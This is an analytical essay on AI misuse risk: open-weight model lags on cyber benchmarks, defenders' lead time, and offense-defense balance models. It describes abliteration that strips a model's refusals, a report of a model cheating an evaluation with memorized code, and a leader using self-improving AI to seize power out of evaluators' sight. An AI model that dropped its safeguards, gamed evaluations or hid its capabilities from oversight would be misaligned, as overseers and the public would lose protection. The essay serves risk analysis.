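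Killing everyone is much harder than killing most people. Some people would be on remote islands, at polar stations or in bunkers, and a human attacker who died in the attack or lost their suppliers could not keep hunting for them. A misaligned superintelligence might be able to keep hunting for years. To match that, a human would probably need a weapon that kept spreading by itself, such as the self-reproducing "mirror" organisms that both Amodei and Nielsen discuss.

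This is a good reason to think that a human who wants only destruction is less likely than a misaligned superintelligence to cause extinction, and it holds even if the defenders don't have better AI. But it gives little reason to think that an attack that kills a billion people is unlikely.

### Are destroyers too few and disorganized to matter?

Hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, and those who do are arguably disorganized, with many of them deterred by the threat of punishment. The historical record gives this view some support. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) reports that several violent groups have shown an interest in destroying humanity, but that their ambition has far exceeded their capability.

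However, Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual and cannot be deterred, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide. Figures like this one rest on little evidence. Torres (2016) complained in *Agential Risks* that researchers had written a great deal about dangerous technologies but neglected the people who might use them.

The number of such people can also change. Ćirković argues that repression radicalizes people, so the intense surveillance that Bostrom considers as a safeguard might create more of the people it is meant to catch, while deradicalization might reduce their number. Ćirković's main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, so this is more a hypothesis than a finding.

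Bostrom suggests that halving the number of destroyers might lower the risk from easily used weapons of mass destruction by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization. Suppose a new technology lets one person kill somewhere between a million people and all 8 billion, with every order of magnitude about equally likely. The number of attackers needed then also varies over about 3.9 orders of magnitude. Halving the number of attackers prevents devastation only if the number needed lies between the new total and the old one. That range covers a factor of two, or 0.3 orders of magnitude, which is about 8% of 3.9.

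Aum Shinrikyo shows that such people are not always disorganized. By Nielsen's account, it had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with significant scientific or technical expertise, and programs to develop chemical and biological weapons. He quotes the historian Charles Townshend, who wrote that police found enough sarin to kill over four million people. Yet the cult's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14. Aum had people, money and intent but lacked the ability to use its stockpile to kill on a large scale. If AI supplied that ability, Aum's failure would be a poor guide to what a similar group could do.

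Amodei thinks the best objection to his argument is that people who could carry out a biological attack may not want to. Such an attack might infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, and could take months of patient work. He replies that some terrorists are patient, as the September 11 hijackers were, and that the motive has to arise only once. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he sees a serious risk of one across millions of people over a few years. Patience will also matter less if AI systems take over more of the planning and troubleshooting.

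Punishment cannot deter someone who expects to die, and Bostrom considers deterrence inadequate against the apocalyptic residual even if the police were certain to catch every attacker. Deterrence works better on blackmailers and would-be rulers, who have something to lose, and on the helpers a destroyer needs. Ćirković thinks even an easy form of mass destruction would probably take a minimum number of people working together, and any of them could inform the police. If an attack takes 20 people and each has a 5% chance of informing, the group has about a 36% chance of keeping its secret. If an obedient AI system can do the work of 18 of them, that chance rises to about 90%.

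## Measure how far ahead defenders are and how long the lead lasts

Defenders normally start with a lead because the company that develops an AI system has it first, followed by its customers and probably its government. Even a system that can do the work of 18 accomplices doesn't help a terrorist who can't get access to it. How well the lead protects defenders depends on how long it lasts and what they do with it.

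How the two sides compare depends on the best model each can run, the computing power each has to run copies of it, and the safeguards that limit what it will do. An advantage in one can make up for a weakness in another. A thief with the world's best model and a single server may get less done than a police agency with last year's model and ten thousand servers.

Computing power usually favors the defenders by a wide margin. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that the record for computing power in a single data center has doubled every seven months. A criminal group renting a few servers cannot match that growth, but an attacker who needs only one success may not have to match it.

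Safeguards can hinder defenders. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic require organizations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting security flaws. A small hospital that has not registered has to use a weaker or more restricted model, while its attackers can run an open-weight model that refuses nothing. The relevant lead is therefore the likely target's, which may be much smaller than that of the best-equipped defender. Open-weight models can also help targets. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* notes that Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July 2026.

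### How misusers get AI systems

A misuser's simplest option is to download an open-weight model, which is somewhat older but gives them full control. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) points out that once a model's weights (its parameters) are public, the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model.

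Besides fine-tuning, people can weaken a model's refusals with abliteration, a technique that alters the model's weights to suppress them. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers used abliteration on GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. They weakened its refusals and found that the model could still do most of its normal work.

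The largest open models do not run on a laptop. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, which take up about 320 gigabytes of memory at one byte each, so a misuser has to buy or rent server chips to run it. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best AI systems within a year.

A misuser can also rent access to a closed model, whose developer keeps the weights private. They get the newest public version immediately, but the developer can monitor their requests and close their account. However, a request from a criminal may look just like one from a security tester. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), gives an example from an open model. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved building exploits, which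 are working attacks on software flaws. Requests to closed models are ambiguous in the same way, although the developers can also check who the customer is.

Someone who steals a closed model's weights avoids both the delay and the monitoring, and might even get an unreleased model. But the thief still needs enough computing power to run it, and the stolen copy does not improve when the developer's models do. Unless the thief can develop it further or steal again, the defenders' lead starts to grow back immediately. Measurements of open-weight models don't capture how likely theft is, so anyone estimating the defenders' lead must separately judge the developers' security.

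### How far open-weight models trail

Several organizations measured in 2026 how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI has one index for general capability, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), and another for cyber skills. AISI compares models on cyber skills only, and CAISI tests both cyber skills and general capability. In the table below, the lag is the age difference between an open-weight model and the closed models it roughly matches.

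| Measurement | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general capability, January–May 2026 | Best available on each day | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, general capability, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, cyber, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, long simulated attacks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
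| Epoch AI, cyber, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

Epoch's general figure of four months depends on a lenient test. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculates them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open model scores higher at least 5% of the time. If the open model's main score has to be higher, the average lag rises to six months. Epoch also warns that the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and companies do not always release their most capable models.

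The gap CAISI measured between GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's closed Mythos Preview depended heavily on the test. On a public set of competition mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Mythos Preview scored 99.5%. On a private software engineering test that CAISI wrote, they scored 41.7% and 80.1%. The private test is better evidence of how far apart the two models were, because a test on which every strong model scores near 100% cannot reveal a gap.

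AISI's longest test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished about level with the older Opus 4.5. AISI's 70 short tasks did not reveal this weakness. AISI cannot tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. The network had no active defenders, so the results may not carry over to a well-guarded company.

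For most of 2025, AISI had measured open models' lag in cyber capabilities at 6 to 10 months, so the lag seems to have shrunk by the middle of 2026. Epoch's October figure doesn't necessarily mean it grew again, since Epoch uses different tests.

The evidence on GLM-5.3 is mixed. Kumari reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits for flaws in part of the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. That suggests a lag of only four or five months behind a model whose improvement over earlier ones AISI had ranked among the largest it had ever seen. But this is a single benchmark, and Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's cyber index draws on about fifteen benchmarks, so its estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag deserves more weight.

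Two security companies have also tested the model. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multistage attack scenarios at least once in an evaluation by Irregular. That was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. In a separate test of finding flaws in open-source code, memorized code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that the researchers examined. The model may therefore be less capable against targets whose code is private.

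A company called A Security avoided that problem by testing models on new web applications with planted flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports the results, which A Security published in November 2026. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws per run, more than any of the five closed models in the test. None of those five came from Anthropic, so the result does not show that open models had caught up with the strongest closed ones.

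Four to seven months is a reasonable estimate of the lag in cyber skills in 2026, though it is shorter on some tasks. AISI cautions against applying its figures to other fields, so the lag in biological skills could be quite different.

### Why capabilities spread while leaders stay ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how the same technical progress can help both followers and leaders. As chips get cheaper and training methods improve, training a model to a given level of capability costs less. More people can then afford to do it (the "access effect"), and anyone who keeps spending the same amount gets a better model (the "performance effect").

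Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and the cost of matching it halves every year. After ten years, someone could train an equally good model for about $1 million. But a developer still spending $1 billion could train a model that would have cost about $1 trillion at the start. The bigger spender therefore reaches each dangerous capability first, and has a better model by the time others reach it.

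The paper's model does not determine how large the leader's advantage will be. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes advances in method that help at every scale from advances that disproportionately help developers with a lot of computing power. A leader would benefit more than others from the second kind, even if everyone could read about them. By contrast, MIT IDE (2026), a research group on the digital economy, expects "meek" models, trained with modest resources, to approach the performance of the best ones because each extra dollar spent on computing power brings less improvement.

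If MIT IDE is right, defenders cannot count on always having better models than attackers and will need protection that works against equally good AI. However, models with similar average scores may still differ greatly on the hardest tasks, as two did in CAISI's private software test, and a difficult attack may depend on those tasks.

### Use the lead before it runs out

A given AI capability, such as guiding a novice through an attack on a power grid, becomes cheaper and more widespread over time, even while the leaders stay ahead. For this reason, the policy researcher Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) against trying to contain dangerous capabilities indefinitely. A government might be able to track the huge computing clusters needed for the newest models, but to control an old capability it would have to watch more and more people with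 ordinary computers.

Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During this time, defenders can use a leading model to see what misusers will soon be able to do, and prepare for it. Some of this preparation needs no AI, such as training the staff of water and power companies or stockpiling protective equipment. To lengthen the buffer, she suggests that developers delay wide release and that researchers forecast dangerous capabilities earlier, so that preparation starts sooner.

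*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to plan this work. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a capability that has already spread to a given extent, through measures that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. For an attack on a power grid, the police might arrest the group before it acts, the operator might patch its software, and engineers might practice restarting the grid by hand. Practicing the restart would still help if an attack got past the patches, and it doesn't require predicting which flaw the attackers will use.

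In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak takes a similar view of models that refuse to answer dangerous questions about biology and weapons. He expects open models to make such refusals ineffective eventually, so he sees refusals as a way to "buy time" for stronger defenses. That time lasts at most until misusers can get a comparable model that doesn't refuse. If open models lag closed ones by five months, a closed model's refusals delay someone who can run an open model by at most about five months.

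Staged release also gives defenders time. A developer gives a new model to trusted users before making it widely available, so they can find and fix problems first. Developers have run programs like this for cyberdefenders, and even open-weight developers can do it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners used the model in controlled environments.

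Two weeks adds little to a lag of four to seven months, and is much less time than many organizations need to replace vulnerable software. A longer delay would help more, but only if other developers with comparable models also waited, because otherwise misusers will download whichever model is published first.

Some commentators think the time for such delays has already passed. In June, Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agreed with the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance that it was no longer possible to keep powerful hacking capabilities from malicious people. Less than two weeks later, CAISI still found a wide gap on the Chrome benchmark, where GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available credit and Mythos Preview earned 57%. In August, GLM-5.3 closed most of the gap, at least by Anthropic's count of complete exploits. The capability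 spread, as Uren expected, but restricting Mythos Preview may have given defenders a few extra months.

A buffer can also end without warning. Toner points out that someone might discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Defenders would then have no lead time for the new capability, because misusers would already have the models. She also doubts that buffers would be enough if AI progressed so fast that several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil.

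### What a lag is worth

How much a lag matters depends partly on how fast AI is improving. If capability doubles every *T* months and misusers are *L* months behind, the leading system is 2^(*L*/*T*) times as capable as theirs.

One way to measure an AI system's capability is by the length of the tasks it can complete, counted in the time they would take a skilled person. If that length doubles every four months and misusers are four months behind, the best system can do tasks twice as long as theirs can. If they are seven months behind, it can do tasks about 3.4 times as long. When the misusers' system can do two-hour tasks, the best system can do four-hour tasks in the first case and nearly seven-hour tasks in the second. The same lag leaves a larger gap when progress is faster. If the length doubled every two months, a four-month lag would mean the best system could do tasks four times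 as long.

However, a system that can do tasks twice as long is not twice as powerful. Suppose the hardest step in an attack takes a skilled person three hours. A system limited to two-hour tasks will probably fail at it, and one that can do four-hour tasks will probably succeed. If the hardest step takes only one hour, both systems can do it and the better one has little advantage. A destroyer's system could therefore be good enough for the attack while still far behind the leading system.

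Extra attempts can also make up for a weaker system. AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated networks cost about $85 at list prices with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so $10,000 would pay for about 118 Opus runs or 8,400 DeepSeek runs. If each Opus run independently had a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 69%. If each DeepSeek run had only a 0.1% chance, the chance of at least one success would still be nearly 100%.

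But repetition doesn't help if the model always gets stuck at the same step, and thousands of failed attempts might alert the target. Repetition also helps much less outside computing, where each attempt may need a laboratory and months of work. The formula's factor is a rough guide to how different the two sides' AI systems are, and it doesn't measure their money, weapons or legal powers.

### Defenders first, attackers first or a runaway leader

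Defenders must finish preparing before misusers can attack. Let *D* be the time defenders need to prepare after a capability first appears, and let *A* be the time misusers need to turn the capability into an attack once they have it. Defenders will be ready in time if *D* is less than *L* + *A*.

If attackers get a model four months after defenders do and need one more month to attack, defenders have five months to prepare. A browser maker that can fix a flaw and update most users within two months will be ready. A hospital that takes a year to replace its software will be exposed for seven months. Both face the same attacker with the same model, so we can't judge from an average lag whether defenders in general are safe.

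If defenders are usually first, newly released open-weight models should find few exploitable flaws in widely used systems, because leading models will already have found most of them and people will have installed the fixes. Tracking how long targets take to install fixes, and comparing that with the lag between leading and open-weight models, would be more informative than only counting the flaws that leading models find, since a flaw remains dangerous until it is fixed.

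Attackers may benefit from new AI tools before defenders do because they adopt them faster. Barak expects this to be a problem in the short run, though he thinks AI will eventually help cyberdefenders more. Many hospitals and city governments cannot afford full-time security staff, and progress by the leading developers will not help them until someone sets up the new defenses. A critic of open release quoted by The Next Web says a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital cannot.

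A software fix can help attackers before it protects anyone, because it reveals where the flaw is. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users. Signs of this problem in practice would include more attacks on flaws that already have a fix, especially against organizations that are slow to update.

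The lead might instead grow without limit if the leader's AI took over much of the work of improving AI. Better systems would speed up the leader's research, which would produce still better systems, while everyone else continued at the old pace. This could give the leader a decisive advantage and the means to seize power.

For example, suppose everyone's capability doubles every four months and the leader is four months ahead, so the leader's capability is twice the others'. The leader's doubling time then falls to two months, while the others' stays the same. Over the next year, the leader's capability doubles six times and the others' three times, so the ratio between them grows from 2 to 16. Epoch measures the lag as the time since the leader was at the others' present level, and that lag only grows from four months to eight. Someone who tracked only the lag could mistake a fast-growing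 lead for a modest slowdown among the followers.

The difference in current ability is therefore worth tracking too. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index in June 2026, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, while the best closed model scored 60. A gap like that is not alarming by itself. In a runaway lead, the gap would widen over several generations of models, with the leader's progress speeding up while the followers' pace stayed about the same.

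A single large jump in capability can at first look like the start of a runaway lead. Mythos Preview was a major advance in building exploits, but an open model nearly matched it on the Chrome benchmark within about five months, so its lead on that task does not appear to be a runaway one. Theft, or the spread of new methods to other developers, could also narrow a lead.

Public data might not show a runaway lead, since a company whose AI was rapidly improving itself could keep its best models private. The published lag would then be the gap between open models and systems the company had already surpassed. To notice the lead while there was still time to respond, outside evaluators would need access to the company's internal models and to records of how much of its research those models were doing.

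## Ask whether equal AI on both sides favors attack or defense

Suppose the defenders' lead has run out, and a criminal gang has AI as good as that of the hospital it wants to attack. The gang needs only one way in and can choose when to strike, while the hospital has to protect every computer and keep treating patients. But the hospital designs its own network and can monitor it. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favors attackers and nine that it favors defenders. He expects AI to strengthen some of these advantages, weaken others and leave some unchanged, and he doubts that cyber conflict has a single offense-defense balance.

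Equal improvement can also change the odds. If both sides become twice as good at finding software flaws, the attacker may gain more or less than the defender, depending on how good each side was to begin with.

### A ratio that changes with spending

In 1978, the political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic definition of the offense-defense balance, as a ratio of defensive to offensive spending. He also asked whether striking first brings an advantage, which later writers usually treat as a separate question.

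Some later definitions invert the ratio. If an attacker needs $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) object that this definition assumes the same ratio at every level of spending, so that $6 million would be just enough to beat $2 million, and that it treats success as all or nothing. They instead use a function *F*(*A*, *D*) for the success an attacker can expect after investing *A* against a defender who has invested *D*. To study parity, one sets *A* equal to *D* and increases both.

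*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) refines the ratio by measuring the effect of one more unit of AI on each side. It divides the security the target loses when the attacker gets one more unit by the security it gains when the defender does. If the result is above 1, a tool that gives both sides one more unit makes the target less secure. Like Garfinkel and Dafoe's measures, this ratio can change as the two sides invest more.

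All of these ratios are hard to measure. Stuxnet, a computer worm designed by the United States and Israel, attacked Iran's nuclear enrichment facilities in 2010. According to ISSF's *AR83 Response*, part of a scholarly exchange about Rebecca Slayton's work, the attackers probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars and the defenders only tens of millions. Those costs alone suggest that the field favors defense, but neither side was likely to care much about them because each valued Iran's nuclear program at around $10 billion a year.

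Slayton concludes in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* that any measurement of the balance has to include an operation's value to each side as well as its cost, and that the balance depends heavily on the organizations' skill. Estimates of the cost of a cyberattack are unreliable, and Lohn cites figures that differ by a factor of a million.

### Why attack may gain first and defense later

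Garfinkel and Dafoe's main finding is that growing investment on both sides often helps attackers at first and defenders later. They call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

Their first model is of a ground invasion. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly along the border. The attacker concentrates its troops at a few points and breaks through where its local advantage is large enough. Suppose the border has ten points, each with room for one division per side, and an attacker needs twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. In the model, the force that gets through at each point is the attacker's strength there minus twice the defender's.

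The two armies are equal in size in every case. With one division each, the attacker sends its whole division to one point, where it meets a tenth of a division, and the equivalent of 0.8 divisions gets through. With two divisions each, 1.2 get through. With four each, the number falls back to 0.8. With five each, none get through, because half a division now guards every point, which is enough to stop the one attacking division that can fit there.

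France's Maginot Line, a chain of fortifications on its eastern border, failed in 1940 partly because it did not extend along the Belgian border. Cost seems to have been a significant reason France didn't extend it. Garfinkel and Dafoe think France might have done better if both France and Germany had spent twice as much.

Software flaws can follow the same pattern. The attacker can use any flaw it finds that the defender has not found and fixed. Suppose a program has 20 flaws, and each side finds each flaw with probability *p*, independently. A given flaw lets the attacker in with probability *p*(1 − *p*), so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))^20.

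| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker gets in |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18% |
| 5% | 62% |
| 50% | Over 99% |
| 99% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 2% |

At 1%, the attacker usually finds nothing. At 50%, the attacker can expect to find ten flaws, five of which the defender has missed. At 99%, both sides find almost everything.

In this example, defense benefits only once *p* is high. The attacker's chance stays above 90% as *p* rises from about 0.13 to 0.87. Larger programs require an even higher *p*, and with 2,000 flaws it has to reach about 0.9999 before the attacker's chance falls to 18%. The prospect of an eventual defensive advantage is therefore most reassuring for small, carefully written programs, or if AI becomes almost perfect at finding flaws.

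Even a defender with clearly better AI may not keep an attacker out. If the defender finds each of the 20 flaws with probability 0.8 and the attacker finds each with probability 0.2, the attacker has a 56% chance of getting in.

These figures assume that the two sides search independently. If they use similar tools, they may find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that such overlap helps the defender. If the overlap were complete, the defender would already have fixed every flaw the attacker found. But *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) raises the possibility that randomness in AI systems' output will lead the two sides to different flaws, which would favor attackers even if defenders spent more on the search. Defenders can probably increase the overlap by also searching with the open-weight models that attackers are likely to use, but they can't do this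 with an attacker's private tools.

### Conditions that break the pattern

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce the pattern, though it could also arise without all of them:

- A defender who fully covers a weak point stops almost any attack there.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every weak point.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker can get through at least one poorly covered point.
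- Total harm is close to zero if almost nothing gets through anywhere, but substantial if an attack succeeds at even one point.

Missile defense probably fails the second condition. Suppose a ship launches one interceptor at each incoming missile, each interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping its target, and every missile that gets past hits the ship. On average, 10 missiles would score one hit and 100 missiles would score ten. Doubling both the missiles and the interceptors keeps doubling the damage unless the ship can fill the sky with interceptors. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that it could, because the interceptors would get in one another's way.

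Flaws that nobody can patch also prevent full coverage. If just one of the 20 flaws is in an old machine whose manufacturer has gone out of business, the attacker's chance at *p* = 0.99 rises from 18% to over 99%. Better AI then helps the attacker find the flaw but does not help the defender remove it, although the defender might be able to disconnect the machine.

The same is true of flaws that the defender could patch but doesn't. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) argues that reasoning about how the balance between attack and defense scales assumes that defenders will invest as threats grow. The largest technology companies may do this, but many other organizations run old software, and only 32% of British businesses in a government survey had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks.

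New flaws can also appear while defenders are fixing the old ones. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) proves that repeated testing and repair will eventually stop every possible attack on a system if the number of possible attacks is finite, testing can still find each remaining one, and every repair works and lasts. If new kinds of attack keep becoming possible without limit, defenders can eventually stop each one and still never be protected against all of them at once.

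Finding flaws faster is also not enough if patching remains slow. In the main model of *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), the expected number of successful exploits stays finite only if the discovery and repair of flaws both grow faster than attackers' activity. If a company's AI finds flaws in minutes but its managers still take a month to approve each patch, only discovery has improved.

Speeding up attack and defense equally can be harmless if every stage speeds up. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models flaws as a queue, in which they arrive and wait for someone to exploit or fix them. When AI makes both attack and defense four times as fast, flaws enter and leave the queue faster, but the queue doesn't get longer. When AI speeds up only attack, the expected number of open flaws rises substantially. Doubling the speed of both sides is therefore different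 from doubling their chances of finding a flaw.

### One success in many attempts

*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) shows how several layers of defense can overcome the large advantage an attacker seems to have when the attacker can fail thousands of times and the defender cannot fail even once. If each layer fails with probability *q*, an attacker has to get past *n* layers, and there are *N* independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *q*^*n*)^*N*.

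If ten layers of defense each fail 43% of the time, an attacker who makes five attempts has about a 0.1% chance of succeeding at least once. A millionfold increase in attempts would overwhelm those ten layers, but adding 17 more of the same quality, which less than triples the total, would bring the risk back to 0.1%.

This helps defenders only if the layers are independent. A stolen administrator's password might defeat half of them at once. Extra layers also slow down a company's own staff. An attacker who learns from each failure does much better than one who starts again every time. If a layer stays broken once defeated, an attacker needs only about 13 failed attempts on average to get through the original ten layers.

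Detection then becomes more important. Lohn considers 100,000 attackers who learn in this way and face 15 layers, each taking an average of 20 attempts to break. If the defender has a 5% chance of noticing each attempt and repairs everything afterwards, the chance that any attacker succeeds is below 5%. Doubling the number of layers, the attempts needed per layer or the detection rate reduces that chance to less than one in ten million.

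Relative speed matters a great deal when defenders rely on catching intruders before they get through. In another of Lohn's models, an intruder's chance of passing *n* layers undetected is *e*^(−*λτn*), where *λ* is the rate at which defenders detect intruders and *τ* is the time an intruder takes to pass each layer. If both sides become twice as fast, *λ* doubles and *τ* halves, so each attempt is as likely to succeed as before, although attackers can make more attempts. With ten layers and *λτ* equal to 1, doubling only the attacker's speed makes each attempt about 150 times as likely to succeed.

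These calculations are a good answer to the argument that attackers must win because they need only one success. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) also found that AI attackers and defenders did roughly equally well in live hacking contests when the defenders had to keep their services running. But layers of defense help only defenders who have installed them, and Lohn says his models are simplifications that don't settle which side AI will favor.

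Attacks that spread by themselves are harder to defend against. Suppose defenders protect 990 of 1,000 computers and an attacker gets into the other ten. If the damage stays there, the defenders have lost 1% of their computers. But if the attacker's program can use those ten to get past the protection on the rest, and the number of infected computers doubles every hour, it will reach all 1,000 within seven hours unless someone stops it. Even if defenders block almost every initial attack, they also have to slow the spread to keep the total harm small. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with disease agents, the most worrying self-spreading weapons, to future work.

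### What shifts the balance for AI

The models above mostly treat AI as a way for each side to do more of what it already does. In *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, Corsi, Kilian and Mallah look instead at how releasing an AI system affects society as a whole. They list six factors that influence whether its harmful or protective uses spread:

- **Raw capability** covers both the range of things a system can do and its skill at each. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has a narrow range but enough skill to help with both new treatments and harmful agents.
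- **Accessibility and control** concern who may use the system, at what price and in what ways.
- **Adaptability** is how easily people can modify the system or transfer its abilities to another one. Defenders can use this to respond to a new threat, and attackers can use it to repurpose a harmless model.
- **Proliferation and release** concern how the system spreads. OpenAI first gave GPT-4 to selected developers, while the developers of BLOOM, another language model, published its parameters.
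- **Safeguards** limit harmful uses.
- **Social and technical context** includes regulation and international tensions.

Most of these factors can favor either side, and the list doesn't weight them. This makes it more useful for explaining why two groups with the same model are unequal than for predicting who will win. For example, an open-weight model may be available to everyone in theory, but a town with a poor internet connection and no technical staff will get little protection from it.

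Corsi, Kilian and Mallah nevertheless think attack is often easier, because exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything. One person can make a fake video, but limiting its effects may require several platforms and news organizations to cooperate. Work on defense can also make attackers stronger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that tools that detect software flaws may help malicious people find and exploit them. Funding such a tool can therefore raise both sides' abilities, which may do more harm than good if they are still at the stage where attackers benefit most.

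### Does the balance rarely change?

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok claimed in 2023 that the offense-defense balance rarely changes. If he is right, equal AI on both sides should leave attackers and defenders roughly where they are now. New technology does usually reach both sides, and victims of a new kind of attack have good reason to find a counter.

The First World War is an important counterexample. *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) notes that most analysts failed to see how far machine guns and barbed wire had tilted the balance toward defense, even though these weapons already existed, so the years of trench warfare surprised the countries involved.

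Nuclear weapons are a harder case for Tabarrok. No country can reliably stop a large nuclear attack, and cities have survived since 1945 largely because governments chose not to launch one. The number of cities destroyed since then therefore doesn't reflect how much easier it has become to destroy a city than to protect it. Restraint and fear of retaliation have made up for the lack of a defense, but they work poorly against destroyers.

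Garfinkel and Dafoe think the effects of adding more weapons of an existing kind are easier to predict than the effects of introducing a new kind. For example, navies had to learn how to fight with the dreadnought, a powerful new type of battleship, but building more dreadnoughts had more predictable effects. Using AI to find more flaws of a familiar kind is like building more dreadnoughts. But AI may also invent new weapons, and then neither the 20-flaw example nor the history of earlier weapons is a reliable guide.

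Tabarrok's claim is therefore a reasonable starting point for contests between well-armed states that have years to adapt to each other, but it is much less reassuring about a weapon that small groups could use before anyone had time to adapt.

### Can strength in one field make up for weakness in another?

Buterin argues that defenders can be safe overall even if attack has the advantage in one field, because strong defenses elsewhere can compensate. Cannons made castles useless, but he thinks it is unclear whether physical warfare as a whole favors attack more than it did a thousand years ago. But nuclear weapons make that comparison doubtful, and it is hard to see how a secure computer network would protect anyone from a biological virus.

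The opposing view is a weakest-link argument. If winning in one field is enough for a takeover, an attacker who can win there does not have to beat the defenders anywhere else.

Whether equal AI favors attack or defense depends on what the attacker's plan requires. Suppose there are five fields, and the attacker has an independent 10% chance of winning in each. The plan has a 41% chance of success if it requires winning in any one field, but only a one-in-100,000 chance if it requires winning in all five.

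A would-be ruler will usually need to win in several areas. He may have to break into computer systems, defeat or win over the armed forces, and control what people hear, so a strong defense in one area can ruin the whole plan. Buterin's argument is therefore fairly persuasive when applied to a would-be ruler, unless a single weapon would make everyone obey.

The weakest-link argument is stronger for a destroyer, who may need only one weapon that works. Defenses in other fields still help if the plan depends on getting past them. Good computer security might stop a group from stealing the design for a virus, and a supplier that checks its customers might refuse to sell the group equipment. But if the group can get the design and the equipment legally, neither defense will stop it.

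## Test computing: cyberattack against cyberdefense

Attackers and defenders already use strong AI against each other in computing, so we can use events there to test the claim that defenders will come out ahead. By late 2026, AI had made software flaws much faster to find and exploit, but fixes were still slow to reach many of the computers that needed them.

### From a flaw to an installed fix

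Someone finds a software flaw, confirms that it is real and reports it to the maintainers, who write and release a patch. Every user then has to install it. By custom, the finder keeps the details private for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch comes out if that is sooner. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that this delay gives users time to update before attackers can exploit the flaw.

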